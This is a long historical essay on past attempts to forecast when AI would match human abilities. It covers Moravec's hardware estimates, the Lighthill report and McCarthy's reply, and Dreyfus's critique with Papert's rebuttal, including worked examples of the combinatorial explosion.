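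Moravec's memory of his early forecast also differs from the text. In 2004 he recalled that reaching a trillion operations a second in ten years would have needed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and a few billion dollars, but his 1976 essay gives the figure as a million dollars. He may have been thinking of an earlier version, since he remembered first writing up the idea in 1974.

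### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's price curve described how much computing power a given sum could buy, but AI researchers also had less and less money to spend on each computer. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, researchers had access to machines costing about $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the end of that decade, all of which provided around 1 MIPS. Over roughly the same period, from 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

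In any forecast based on hardware, the growth factor r for the power available to researchers is the growth in computing per dollar multiplied by the growth in dollars per machine. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the budget for a machine falls to a tenth, r is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the gap never closes.

Moravec blamed the stall partly on military funding, which declined after the Vietnam War and had to be shared among a growing number of research groups. He also blamed the researchers' attitude. In *Intelligent Machines* (1977), he wrote that the field had swept the shortage of computing power "under the rug", partly for fear that AI would look impractical and lose funding. Many researchers, following McCarthy, also believed they did not need more power, though Moravec later called this a minor cause.

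From 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Machines began to read printed text, recognise speech and drive long distances. EQP, the program that solved the Robbins problem, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. On a 1-MIPS machine the same search would have taken nearly five years, longer than most people would have waited.

This explanation let Moravec excuse thirty years of slow progress without giving up hardware as his measure. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples came from a few areas, such as chess, image analysis and speech. Many AI researchers had avoided these areas because they seemed to need a lot of computing power. They chose problems they thought were hard because of how much a program had to know, and faster computers might not help much with those.

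Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He thought that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of computing and stored knowledge. When Hanson asked whether collecting the knowledge would keep pace with hardware, Moravec did not answer directly, but he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received far more computing power. Language models have since used computing power to acquire a great deal of knowledge from text. That was possible only because people had already written the text and put it online, which no one could have predicted from a chart of processor speeds.

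Hanson also asked why, if computing power determined the pace of progress, funders should not dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec considered 1,000 researchers who each cost $100,000 a year and have a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. If the price of computing halves every year, each researcher's computer reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on their computers, they reach that level in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He thus conceded that progress depends on people as well as machines, so even a perfect forecast of hardware would not fully determine the date.

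### The hardware of the 2020s

The figure of 100 million MIPS was very uncertain. Moravec checked it against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary program used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for the estimate.

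This is a weak check, because nobody had measured what fraction of his brain's computing power Kasparov used. If the estimate for the brain had been a hundred times larger, one part in 3,000 would have sounded plausible too. Better software also changes the answer. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining only about 8 million positions a second.

In the same commentary, the researcher Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, not 100,000 times. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too low, but a smaller ratio should make it too high, since it would give only 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Moravec preferred to compare volumes because one neuron with many connections may do the work of dozens of neurons with few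 connections.

Sandberg also made an estimate from the cortex. He assumed 100 million groups of neurons, each connected to about 1 per cent of the others, and each connection carrying 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this comes to 10 billion MIPS. The highest of these figures is 10,000 times the lowest. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every year, going from the lowest to the highest would take 13 years.

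The 1998 hardware forecast was impressive, however, when judged by its own figure. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and can perform about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is slightly more than the 100 trillion Moravec wanted, five years early and at about twice his price, without adjusting for inflation. The units are not quite the same, because the card reaches this speed only when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once.

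Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections. He expected computer memory to grow in step with speed, because computers had always had roughly one megabyte for each MIPS. But the RTX 5090 has only 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain.

Such a card does not give its owner a machine with human abilities. The strongest AI systems run on many specialised processors in data centres, and training them takes far more computation than running them. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the card about 6,000 years at full speed. Moravec anticipated that training would need more computing power than running. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the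 robots' own, and then copy the results. But even a computer a thousand times as fast as the card would need about six years to train GPT-4.

Moravec expected machines to match human abilities gradually, rather than as soon as the hardware was cheap enough. He compared improving computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he thought the water would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

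## Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

Three years before he answered Moravec, McCarthy had defended AI on British television against Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill had surveyed the field for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, and his survey appears with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He thought a general-purpose intelligent program was as remote as ever. His main reason was the combinatorial explosion, which stops methods that solve small problems from solving large ones. If he was right, researchers could keep improving their programs on small problems without getting much closer to human ability.

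### An outsider's survey

By 1971 the Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer that Moravec later used in his comparison with the brain. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted a report from someone outside the field. Lighthill spent about two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Lighthill worked 39 full days, at £12.60 a day.

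The report was less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the Council steered Lighthill at the outset, and *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) adds that the Council was worried about the cost of American computers and research that had not delivered the promised results. This is a good reason to check Lighthill's judgements of particular projects, but his argument about the combinatorial explosion does not depend on who commissioned the report.

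Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, which aims to replace people at specific tasks such as reading print or assembling products;
- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, which aim to explain how brains and minds work;
- B, the bridge between them, which he also called "building robots".

Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing useful work, including a chess program. He approved of A and C, although both had disappointed him. He thought the case for B depended on what it contributed to the other two, and that it contributed little. He also repeated a theory that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. The Sussex psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

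Lighthill probably got this division of the field from Michie, whose laboratory had the most to lose from it. According to Agar, Michie had drawn a similar picture in an earlier report to the Council. It showed a dumbbell with computer science at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them.

Lighthill had mixed but substantial evidence for his pessimism. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Chess programs played like experienced county club players, and masters beat them easily. The programs that did well, such as DENDRAL, relied on a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject that people had put in. Meanwhile, "able and respected scientists" were writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare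 such letters with how earlier predictions had turned out.

The program that impressed Lighthill most was Terry Winograd's at MIT, which held a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. He praised it at length, but pointed out that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation about this small world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working in a much larger world.

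### Six blocks and forty

Sutherland put the explosion into a formula: with n options at each step, a solution of r steps is one of n^r paths.

Suppose a program must rearrange some blocks on a table, in as many moves as there are blocks. With six blocks, it can pick up any of the six and put it on any of the other five or on the table, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 options. A plan of six moves is therefore one of 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion. (This overstates the number somewhat, because a block with another on top of it cannot move.) If a computer checks a million plans a second, the time grows like this:

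| Blocks | Possible plans | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 9.8 million | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 2.2 billion | 36 minutes |
| 7 | 680 billion | 8 days |
| 8 | 280 trillion | 9 years |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | 3 million years |

A computer a thousand times as fast could handle seven blocks within an hour, but not eight. Lighthill was describing this effect when he wrote that in theorem proving the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

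Suppose a programmer adds a rule of thumb that leaves only three sensible moves at each step, however many blocks there are. The program then takes less than a thousandth of a second for six blocks and about an hour for 20. This is much faster, but 40 blocks would still take nearly 400,000 years. Another programmer notices that the program can spread all the blocks out on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This never takes more than two moves per block, so 40 blocks need at most 80 moves and no search.

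All three programs can solve the six-block problem within an hour, so testing them only on small problems would show that they work, but not that two of them are useless for 40 blocks. Similarly, if a program went from three blocks to six in five years, whether it will manage twelve in another five depends on how it works rather than on how many blocks it can already handle. In the formula t = ln G / ln r, neither the gap nor the growth rate measured on small problems necessarily applies to large ones.

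Lighthill objected that the knowledge in successful programs came from the programmers, who had supplied the rules of thumb, so he gave them most of the credit for the intelligence. In the example, a person thought of building the towers from the bottom up. Sutherland accepted that no way was in sight to make a program create its own rules, but he saw no proof that it was impossible. He thought it "almost an act of faith" to suppose that good rules could not control the explosion in a large body of knowledge.

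Sutherland was right about this. The combinatorial explosion affects people as well as machines, yet people still cook dinner in kitchens with hundreds of objects, so some way of avoiding the search must exist. Lighthill had a strong argument against particular methods, but it could not show that machines would never use better ones.

He also thought that problem solving was only a small part of what makes humans unique. He argued that people need feelings and relationships with others to see which problems are the right ones to solve. This suggests that machines lack something that no test of problem solving would measure, though he did not base his verdict on it.

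### A science of mechanisms

McCarthy replied in 1974 with *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving apart from any application and from how animals or people solve problems.

McCarthy argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Any solver also has to pick out the few relevant facts from everything it knows and split a problem into parts it can think about separately. Researchers can study these mechanisms by building programs that use them and seeing where the programs fail.

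Alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed among the field's results, is a good example. Suppose a chess program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw. It then considers another move and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins the program's queen for nothing. It can reject that second move without examining the other replies. If the program always examines the best moves first, looking four moves ahead takes about 1,800 lines of play instead of 810,000, and it chooses the same move. The work still grows exponentially, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with similar effort. The method works for checkers as well as chess and does not depend on how human players think.

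Michie made a similar case with an analogy to flight. The connection between aircraft and birds is the science of aerodynamics, not the wind tunnels engineers build to test it. He regarded robots as similar test equipment for a theory of intelligence, which he admitted was still primitive.

The other two replies were more favourable to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with him and thought "artificial intelligence" was a harmful label for a very mixed set of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh, thought AI was valuable mainly for explaining human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science". But he sympathised with Sutherland's view that B should stand for basic research, because skills such as reading bad handwriting and finding a chess strategy seem to raise the same general problems.

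McCarthy rejected several of Lighthill's criticisms. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft, which used conventional engineering and performed better than pilots. McCarthy answered that these systems relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that a machine would need AI to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and avoid cows. Lighthill had also said that the intelligence of a chess program lay in its formula for evaluating positions. McCarthy replied that the first chess programmers had assumed this too, but experiments showed that programs usually lost because they had not examined the right line of play.

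McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the purpose of heuristics was to reduce it. This is a fair correction to the history, but it doesn't show that researchers had overcome the problem. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

### What McCarthy conceded

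Under the heading "Did We Deserve It?", McCarthy listed faults in AI research that Lighthill had missed. One was the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and reports the success without explaining which mechanisms were responsible. McCarthy's example was a newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as though the programs could not be inspected.

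Forecasters would need to know how each of the three block-stacking programs worked before they could conclude much from its success with six blocks.

McCarthy also attributed some of the failed forecasts to misplaced faith in general problem-solving schemes. Every so often, he wrote, a researcher devised a scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once someone supplied the relevant knowledge, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver or the MIT programming language PLANNER. Belief in these schemes had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times. McCarthy thought the goals might have been achieved if the inventors had been right about their schemes. He expected that one such scheme would eventually prove adequate, and asked inventors to be more guarded until then.

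On this account, the forecasters went wrong by assuming they already had all the ingredients. McCarthy judged that AI had been only moderately successful so far, and that it had progressed faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences.

### Why McCarthy gave no date

In a 1974 piece for general readers, McCarthy described the field's ultimate practical goal as a program with all the intellectual abilities of a human, and more if possible. He thought existing computers were the right kind of machine because a computer with enough memory can carry out any computation that any other machine can. He also expected that once machines were as intelligent as people, more speed and memory would be enough to make them much more intelligent.

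But McCarthy said nobody could estimate how far away this was. He thought researchers almost certainly needed some conceptual breakthroughs before they could even estimate what programs they would have to write. Turing had calculated how many programmers he would need by assuming he knew roughly how much code they would have to write, but McCarthy thought nobody knew this.

McCarthy therefore accepted machine intelligence in principle but rejected the usual way of predicting when it would arrive. *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for the television debate, also argues that human-level machines "may take a long time", so 25 years without one did not mean that the field had failed.

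In 1974 McCarthy reported that a program had beaten the best human players at kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, and that another played checkers at master level. Chess programs were rated about 1750, below the 2200 needed for master level, and the best Go program could not beat a complete beginner. McCarthy attributed these differences more to the mechanisms each game required than to how hard people had worked on it. A forecaster could not have used the date when programs mastered checkers to predict when they would play Go well, because good Go programs needed mechanisms that nobody had yet found.

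Even the figures for chess were little help. Programs were 450 points short of master level and had hardly improved for several years, so a simple extrapolation would have put it in the remote future. In fact Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, earned the American title of master in 1983. McCarthy bet £250 that programs would do better by 1978, and he lost that year when the chess master David Levy won a match against the best program. But he had already written that he did not see how to set a date by which the field had to solve the problem.

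He still held this view sixteen years later. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990), he put human performance in all domains "between 5 years and 500 years" away, the same range he had given a reporter in 1977. He thought the field had made an important advance since then, in the logic of conclusions that new information can overturn. Keeping the same range is still reasonable if nobody knows how many more such advances are needed. As a precedent, he cited the development of logic, which took 150 years to get from Leibniz to Boole and another 40 to get to Frege.

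Hardly any outcome could prove such a wide range wrong, and it gave the Science Research Council little help in deciding how much to spend. McCarthy could say that the problem was worth studying however long it took, but a funder with a limited budget still had to compare it with other problems.

### The television debate and the money

The BBC filmed the debate at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973. According to *BBC TV*, from AIAI at the University of Edinburgh, the participants were Lighthill, Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh. The programme's description, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, refers to earlier predictions that robots would compete with people over a wide range of activities by 2000, and raises the question of whether these dreams were fading.

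Michie was there to defend his own field and, in effect, his own laboratory. The published survey left out all of Lighthill's comments on particular British projects, but Edinburgh had one of the country's two main AI groups, the one building robots. In his written reply, Michie had asked whether the attack on robots was aimed at British work and, if so, why Lighthill had not said so and had not asked to see the robot when he visited Edinburgh. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without inviting their opinions.

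McCarthy compared AI to the study of turbulence in fluids, Lighthill's own subject. Scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it, he said, so why should AI have to succeed in 25? McCarthy recalled that he was "completely floored" when Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC cut the exchange, which McCarthy regretted because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Other researchers kept studying turbulence and made considerable progress.

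According to Bushell, money for basic AI research in Britain soon ran out. An overview published with the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale until the government's Alvey programme for computing brought new support in the 1980s.

It is harder to say how much of this Lighthill caused. The Council already had doubts when it approached him, and Michie's department had been quarrelling over administration and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970 and Longuet-Higgins in 1974. In a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill claimed that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh by allowing the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie. The report probably hastened and justified cuts that the Council was already inclined to make.

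Lighthill had also predicted that category B would lose prestige and eventually funding if it kept failing. His report went to the people who controlled the funding, so the prediction could help make itself true. The growth rate in an AI forecast depends partly on how many people work on the problem, and an influential enough forecast can change that number.

### Larger computers and new methods

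Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, but his forecasts up to then were mostly right. No machine of the twentieth century had general intelligence, and the field did partly split into specialities such as vision, speech and robotics. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". But he had said that recognising handwritten characters was completely out of reach, and by the late 1990s banks were using computers to read the amounts on cheques.

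Chess is the strongest example of what larger computations can achieve. Belle and Deep Blue won mainly by searching faster, using alpha-beta pruning and other methods that were already familiar in the 1970s. Human players cannot search very far either, so the machines only had to search far enough to make up for the human knowledge they lacked, and could do this without overcoming the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy had wrongly expected master-level chess to require programs that could recognise and reason about general patterns in a position.

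Lighthill was closer to the truth about Go. A player often has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means nearly 4 billion lines of play, almost 5,000 times as many as in chess. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Go programs were still no match for a good amateur. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In place of Lighthill's human-supplied rules, it used neural networks that had learned from millions of positions to suggest promising moves and judge who was winning, so it could ignore nearly all the possible lines.

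Progress in language similarly came from a different method, not from adding objects to Winograd's table. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text by adjusting billions of numbers to predict the next word, and they do not search through every combination of the facts they have learned. They can discuss almost any subject, which Lighthill had good reason to think Winograd's methods would never allow.

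These new methods also needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1973, so the credit can't be divided neatly between ideas and hardware. But the block-stacking example suggests roughly what better hardware would have achieved alone. A 2025 graphics card performs roughly 100 million times as many operations a second as a PDP-10. That speed-up would let the program that checks every plan handle nine blocks instead of six.

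Lighthill's objection to exhaustive search still stands, and later successes mostly avoided such search. But he was wrong to treat the failure of existing methods as strong evidence about general-purpose programs, because he couldn't know which methods people would invent.

McCarthy was right that the field needed new ideas, but he misjudged which ones. In 1990 he still expected many of the remaining problems to involve expressing common sense in mathematical logic, but language models later acquired much of their common sense without it. Since even he, a founder of the field, could not tell which breakthroughs were coming, he was surely right not to say when they would come. He had also written in 1974 that AI research had not yet reached the point where faster computation alone would allow large advances. It reached something like that point about forty years later, with neural networks,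 and no measurement of the programs of 1974 could have predicted the date.

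## Hubert Dreyfus against the continuum

Lighthill doubted that the methods of 1972 could solve large problems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already attacked the belief that led researchers to expect success. Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, first presented his criticisms in a 1964 talk at RAND, where Armer worked. RAND published them in December 1965 as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In the summary, he wrote that a few early successes, together with the belief that "intelligent activities differ only in their degree of complexity", had convinced researchers that a digital computer could simulate any mental performance.

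Dreyfus accepted that the successes were genuine. He rejected the belief because he thought people handle information in three ways that programs could not. By Adler's definition, that would make the difference between people and programs one of kind.

### Three human abilities

Dreyfus called the first ability fringe consciousness, meaning a dim awareness of things we are not attending to. His main example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player began by noticing that an opposing rook was undefended, and then worked through possible moves one at a time. Dreyfus called this move-by-move search "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it, but he did not think the player had found the rook that way. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, which is hardly enough to check every piece and its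 possible defenders. Dreyfus suggested that cues from all over the board make one area look interesting, much as the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a facade because we are vaguely aware of the house behind it.

Betting on horses shows why Dreyfus thought a program could not get the same result from a list. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But occasionally the race depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such fact would never finish, and one that kept to a short list would sometimes miss the fact that mattered.

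The second ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems, using twelve rules for rewriting formulas. Eight made large changes, such as shortening "P or P" to "P", and four made small ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first found a rough solution using only the eight important rules, then filled in the details. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the rules before the program ran, and he thought this was the part that required insight. A second program could perhaps sort the rules for the first, but someone would have to tell it what to look for, or write a third program to do so, and so on without end.

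The third ability, ambiguity tolerance, is most obvious in language. "Stand near me" may mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In both cases the phrase is still imprecise, but precise enough for the purpose. Dreyfus believed that a digital computer needs a definite meaning for every word. Since each word's meaning depends on the others, the computer would have to settle all of them before it could settle any.

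Recognising complicated patterns takes all three abilities. People can identify an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if no list of features fits every Cézanne.

### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by whether they require these abilities.

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | learning nonsense syllables; translating word by word from a dictionary | good |
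| II. Non-formal | solving riddles; translating natural language; recognising varied or distorted patterns | none |
| III. Simple formal | tic-tac-toe; checkers; proving theorems where a mechanical method exists | good |
| IV. Complex formal | chess; Go; proving theorems where no such method exists | slight |

If this classification is right, success in Areas I and III is no evidence about the other two. A computer can look up Russian words in a dictionary whether or not any computer will ever understand a Russian sentence. Someone who was unsure whether a computer could understand Russian should therefore be just as unsure after seeing one look up the words.

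Edward Feigenbaum's program EPAM learned to associate pairs of nonsense syllables, such as DAX and JIR, and its behaviour matched that of human subjects unusually well. Feigenbaum called this a simplified case of language learning. Dreyfus replied that the task left out language itself, because psychologists had introduced nonsense syllables precisely to remove meaning, so that ideally a child and a genius would perform the same.

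Dreyfus blamed the idea of a "multi-dimensional continuum" for encouraging researchers to generalise from the two promising areas to the others. This criticism is unfair to Armer, whose continuum had many separate axes. It implies, much as Dreyfus's four areas do, that progress in one area doesn't guarantee progress in another. The criticism applies better to Feigenbaum and Feldman, who wrote as if progress ran along a single line.

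The border between Areas III and IV is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Dreyfus conceded that simple and complex formal systems differ only in degree, but said that in practice this "turns out" to be a difference in kind because of the combinatorial explosion. Checkers has about seven legal moves per position, so looking six moves ahead means examining about 118,000 lines of play. In chess, the same search involves 729 million. Adler would have called this a superficial difference in kind, because a difference in quantity explains it. A much faster computer or a better way of discarding moves could therefore remove it.

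### The tree and the moon

Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that by this definition, someone who had just climbed a tree could say he was on his way to the moon. He had in mind claims such as theirs that a program answering baseball questions in a very restricted vocabulary was an important initial step toward discovering how understanding works.

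The formula t = ln G / ln r shows the flaw in the climber's claim. Suppose he has climbed 20 metres and doubles his height every year. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, or 19 million times as far, so by the formula he would reach it in 24 years. But the tallest known trees are about 115 metres high, so he would reach the top of even one of those during the third year.

Dreyfus offered the tree as an example of a discontinuity, but height is continuous, and the climber does get closer to the moon. The discontinuity is in the means of travel, since climbing works only as far as the treetop. The example therefore supports a more useful point than the one Dreyfus intended. Even if machines and people differ only in degree, the methods that produced the first improvements may not produce the rest.

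Dreyfus made a similar point by rewriting Feigenbaum and Feldman's passage about the continuum as an alchemist's boast. The alchemist says that nobody has ever proved there is an insurmountable hurdle on the way to the philosopher's stone, so there is no reason to think we shall never find it. Dreyfus added that scientists did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they had stopped doing alchemy and learned about the atomic nucleus. Although the goal was possible, the alchemists were wrong to think that their beautifully coloured solutions were bringing it closer.

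Armer had written that there was no evidence of a boundary close to the machines of the day. Dreyfus replied that the difficulties of the past few years were such evidence, and suggested that "the boundary is near". He also offered the activities in Area II as the kind of milestones Armer had asked for, but said that a machine able to reach them "could not be" a digital computer. This was a clear prediction, although he put no date on it.

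### Bar-Hillel and the first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quoted at length, had watched early success mislead people in machine translation. In his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that when the first conference on the subject met in June 1952, he was probably the only person spending more than half his time on it. The whole field then had the equivalent of about three full-time workers and cost little more than $10,000 a year. By 1964, according to Dreyfus, five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

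The first results gave machine translation researchers some reason for optimism. Bar-Hillel (1962) described experiments in which researchers replaced each Russian word with one or more English words from a simulated mechanical dictionary. An expert in the subject could usually make good sense of the result, with enough time and effort. Researchers also learned to handle idioms and made progress in working out sentence structure. Many came to feel that they would soon have a working system.

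Bar-Hillel thought this was an illusion. In his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research, he called it unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and high quality. His most famous argument, from the following year, concerns a boy, Little John, looking for his toy box. "Finally he found it. The box was in the pen." English readers know at once that this is a playpen, because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to choose the right meaning, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

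The mathematician Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, had proposed that a computer could determine the meaning of any word by examining enough of the words around it. In an appendix to his survey, Bar-Hillel objected that this works only for an intelligent reader, who already knows a lot about the world. He also dismissed the idea of giving the computer an encyclopaedia, because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. As Nirenburg (1995) summarised the argument, high-quality translation requires machines that can process meaning.

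Bar-Hillel's pessimism held up well for several decades. The translation researcher Elliott Macklovitch titled his paper for a 1995 symposium *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch, 1996).

In 2012 Dreyfus attributed such optimism to the "first-step fallacy", a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as measurable progress toward a distant goal. Dreyfus pointed out that calling something a first step already assumes that there is a last one. Someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since made the same criticism of more recent AI.

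Some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, and in 1919 two pilots crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Longer flights needed better engines and stronger aircraft, but the planes stayed in the air the same way. An early success is evidence about a distant goal only if the same method can reach that goal, and researchers often do not know at the time whether it can.

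Dreyfus went further in 2012, when he said there was no reason to think that researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible. The fallacy does not support this, because it shows only that an early success may not be a step toward the goal. That autumn, a neural network won the main annual image recognition competition by a wide margin, and researchers soon used similar methods for speech and translation.

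### Papert's reply and the MacHack game

Papert's reply of January 1968 was often contemptuous, but it usefully separated three of Dreyfus's claims: that digital computers have a limit somewhere, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what machines could already do. Papert thought it unremarkable that computers have limits, since people have them too. He cared about where the limits were, and complained that Dreyfus never approached this as a question of quantity. Dreyfus treated whether computers can play chess as a yes-or-no question, when some computers could play it to some degree. He drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do.

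Dreyfus wrote that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead, and he used this to distinguish checkers from chess. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". With seven legal moves per position, looking twenty moves ahead means examining about 80 million billion lines of play, which would take a computer about 2,500 years at a million a second. Checkers programs looked that far ahead only when captures left the players few choices, and Papert said that chess programs could do the same. Checkers was therefore not as simple as Dreyfus supposed, and the success of checkers programs was better evidence about chess than he allowed.

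Papert responded to Dreyfus's claim of stagnation by pointing out that Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from an anthology of early papers. Dreyfus had written that in nine years, chess programs had progressed only from playing badly on a six-by-six board to playing badly on a full one. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. MacHack used the kinds of heuristics that Dreyfus thought were inadequate. It had a routine that picked out plausible moves, and its programmers could make it consider every legal move for the first few moves ahead to avoid simple traps.

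SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. His defence is fair, because the sentence began with "Still" and described the programs of 1965, but he had also used those programs as evidence that the boundary was near.

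Papert therefore offered Dreyfus a choice. If MacHack was a significant development, Dreyfus's method had led him to misjudge chess. If MacHack was insignificant because it was not a world champion, the boundary might lie above most people's ability, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary human performance were not deluding themselves.

One amateur's defeat shows that Dreyfus had made a mistake similar to the one he criticised, though it is not evidence about translation or riddles. He inferred from a few years of failure how near a barrier was, just as others had inferred from a few successes how near the goal was. He did it again in an article published in September 1967, where he mentioned that a robot arm took minutes to pick up a block and concluded that the outlook for a robot ping-pong player was not very promising. According to Papert, the time fell by a factor of ten while the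 article was in press. The arm had been slow mainly because the experimenters had chosen an electronic eye that was easy to program, and different equipment could have reduced the time to a fraction of a second.

Papert also objected to the arguments about human abilities. Of course a program that considers only some of the facts about a horse race will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will other intelligent people. Dreyfus was comparing machines with someone who never overlooks anything. Papert also accused him of concluding that no procedure exists whenever he could not think of one. For instance, Dreyfus thought that words whose meanings depend on one another would trap a computer in a circle. Papert replied with two equations:

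x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither unknown has a value until the other does, but a computer can easily find that x is 100 and y is 1.

This refutes the claim that computers cannot handle mutual dependence. It does not show how they could handle it in language, since nobody in 1968 could write down the equations that relate the meanings of "box" and "pen". Papert acknowledged that ambiguity was a serious practical problem. On translation, Dreyfus's pessimism proved more accurate over the next few decades than Papert's insistence that there was no stagnation.

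### Computers of an entirely different sort

Dreyfus accepted that the brain is a physical device that processes information, and he saw no reason why people could not build something similar. But he claimed that significant progress in Areas II and IV would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. A digital computer works with separate states, such as on and off, whereas an analogue computer works with quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage. Dreyfus suggested that an analogue computer might one day use chemical solutions to process information as the brain does.

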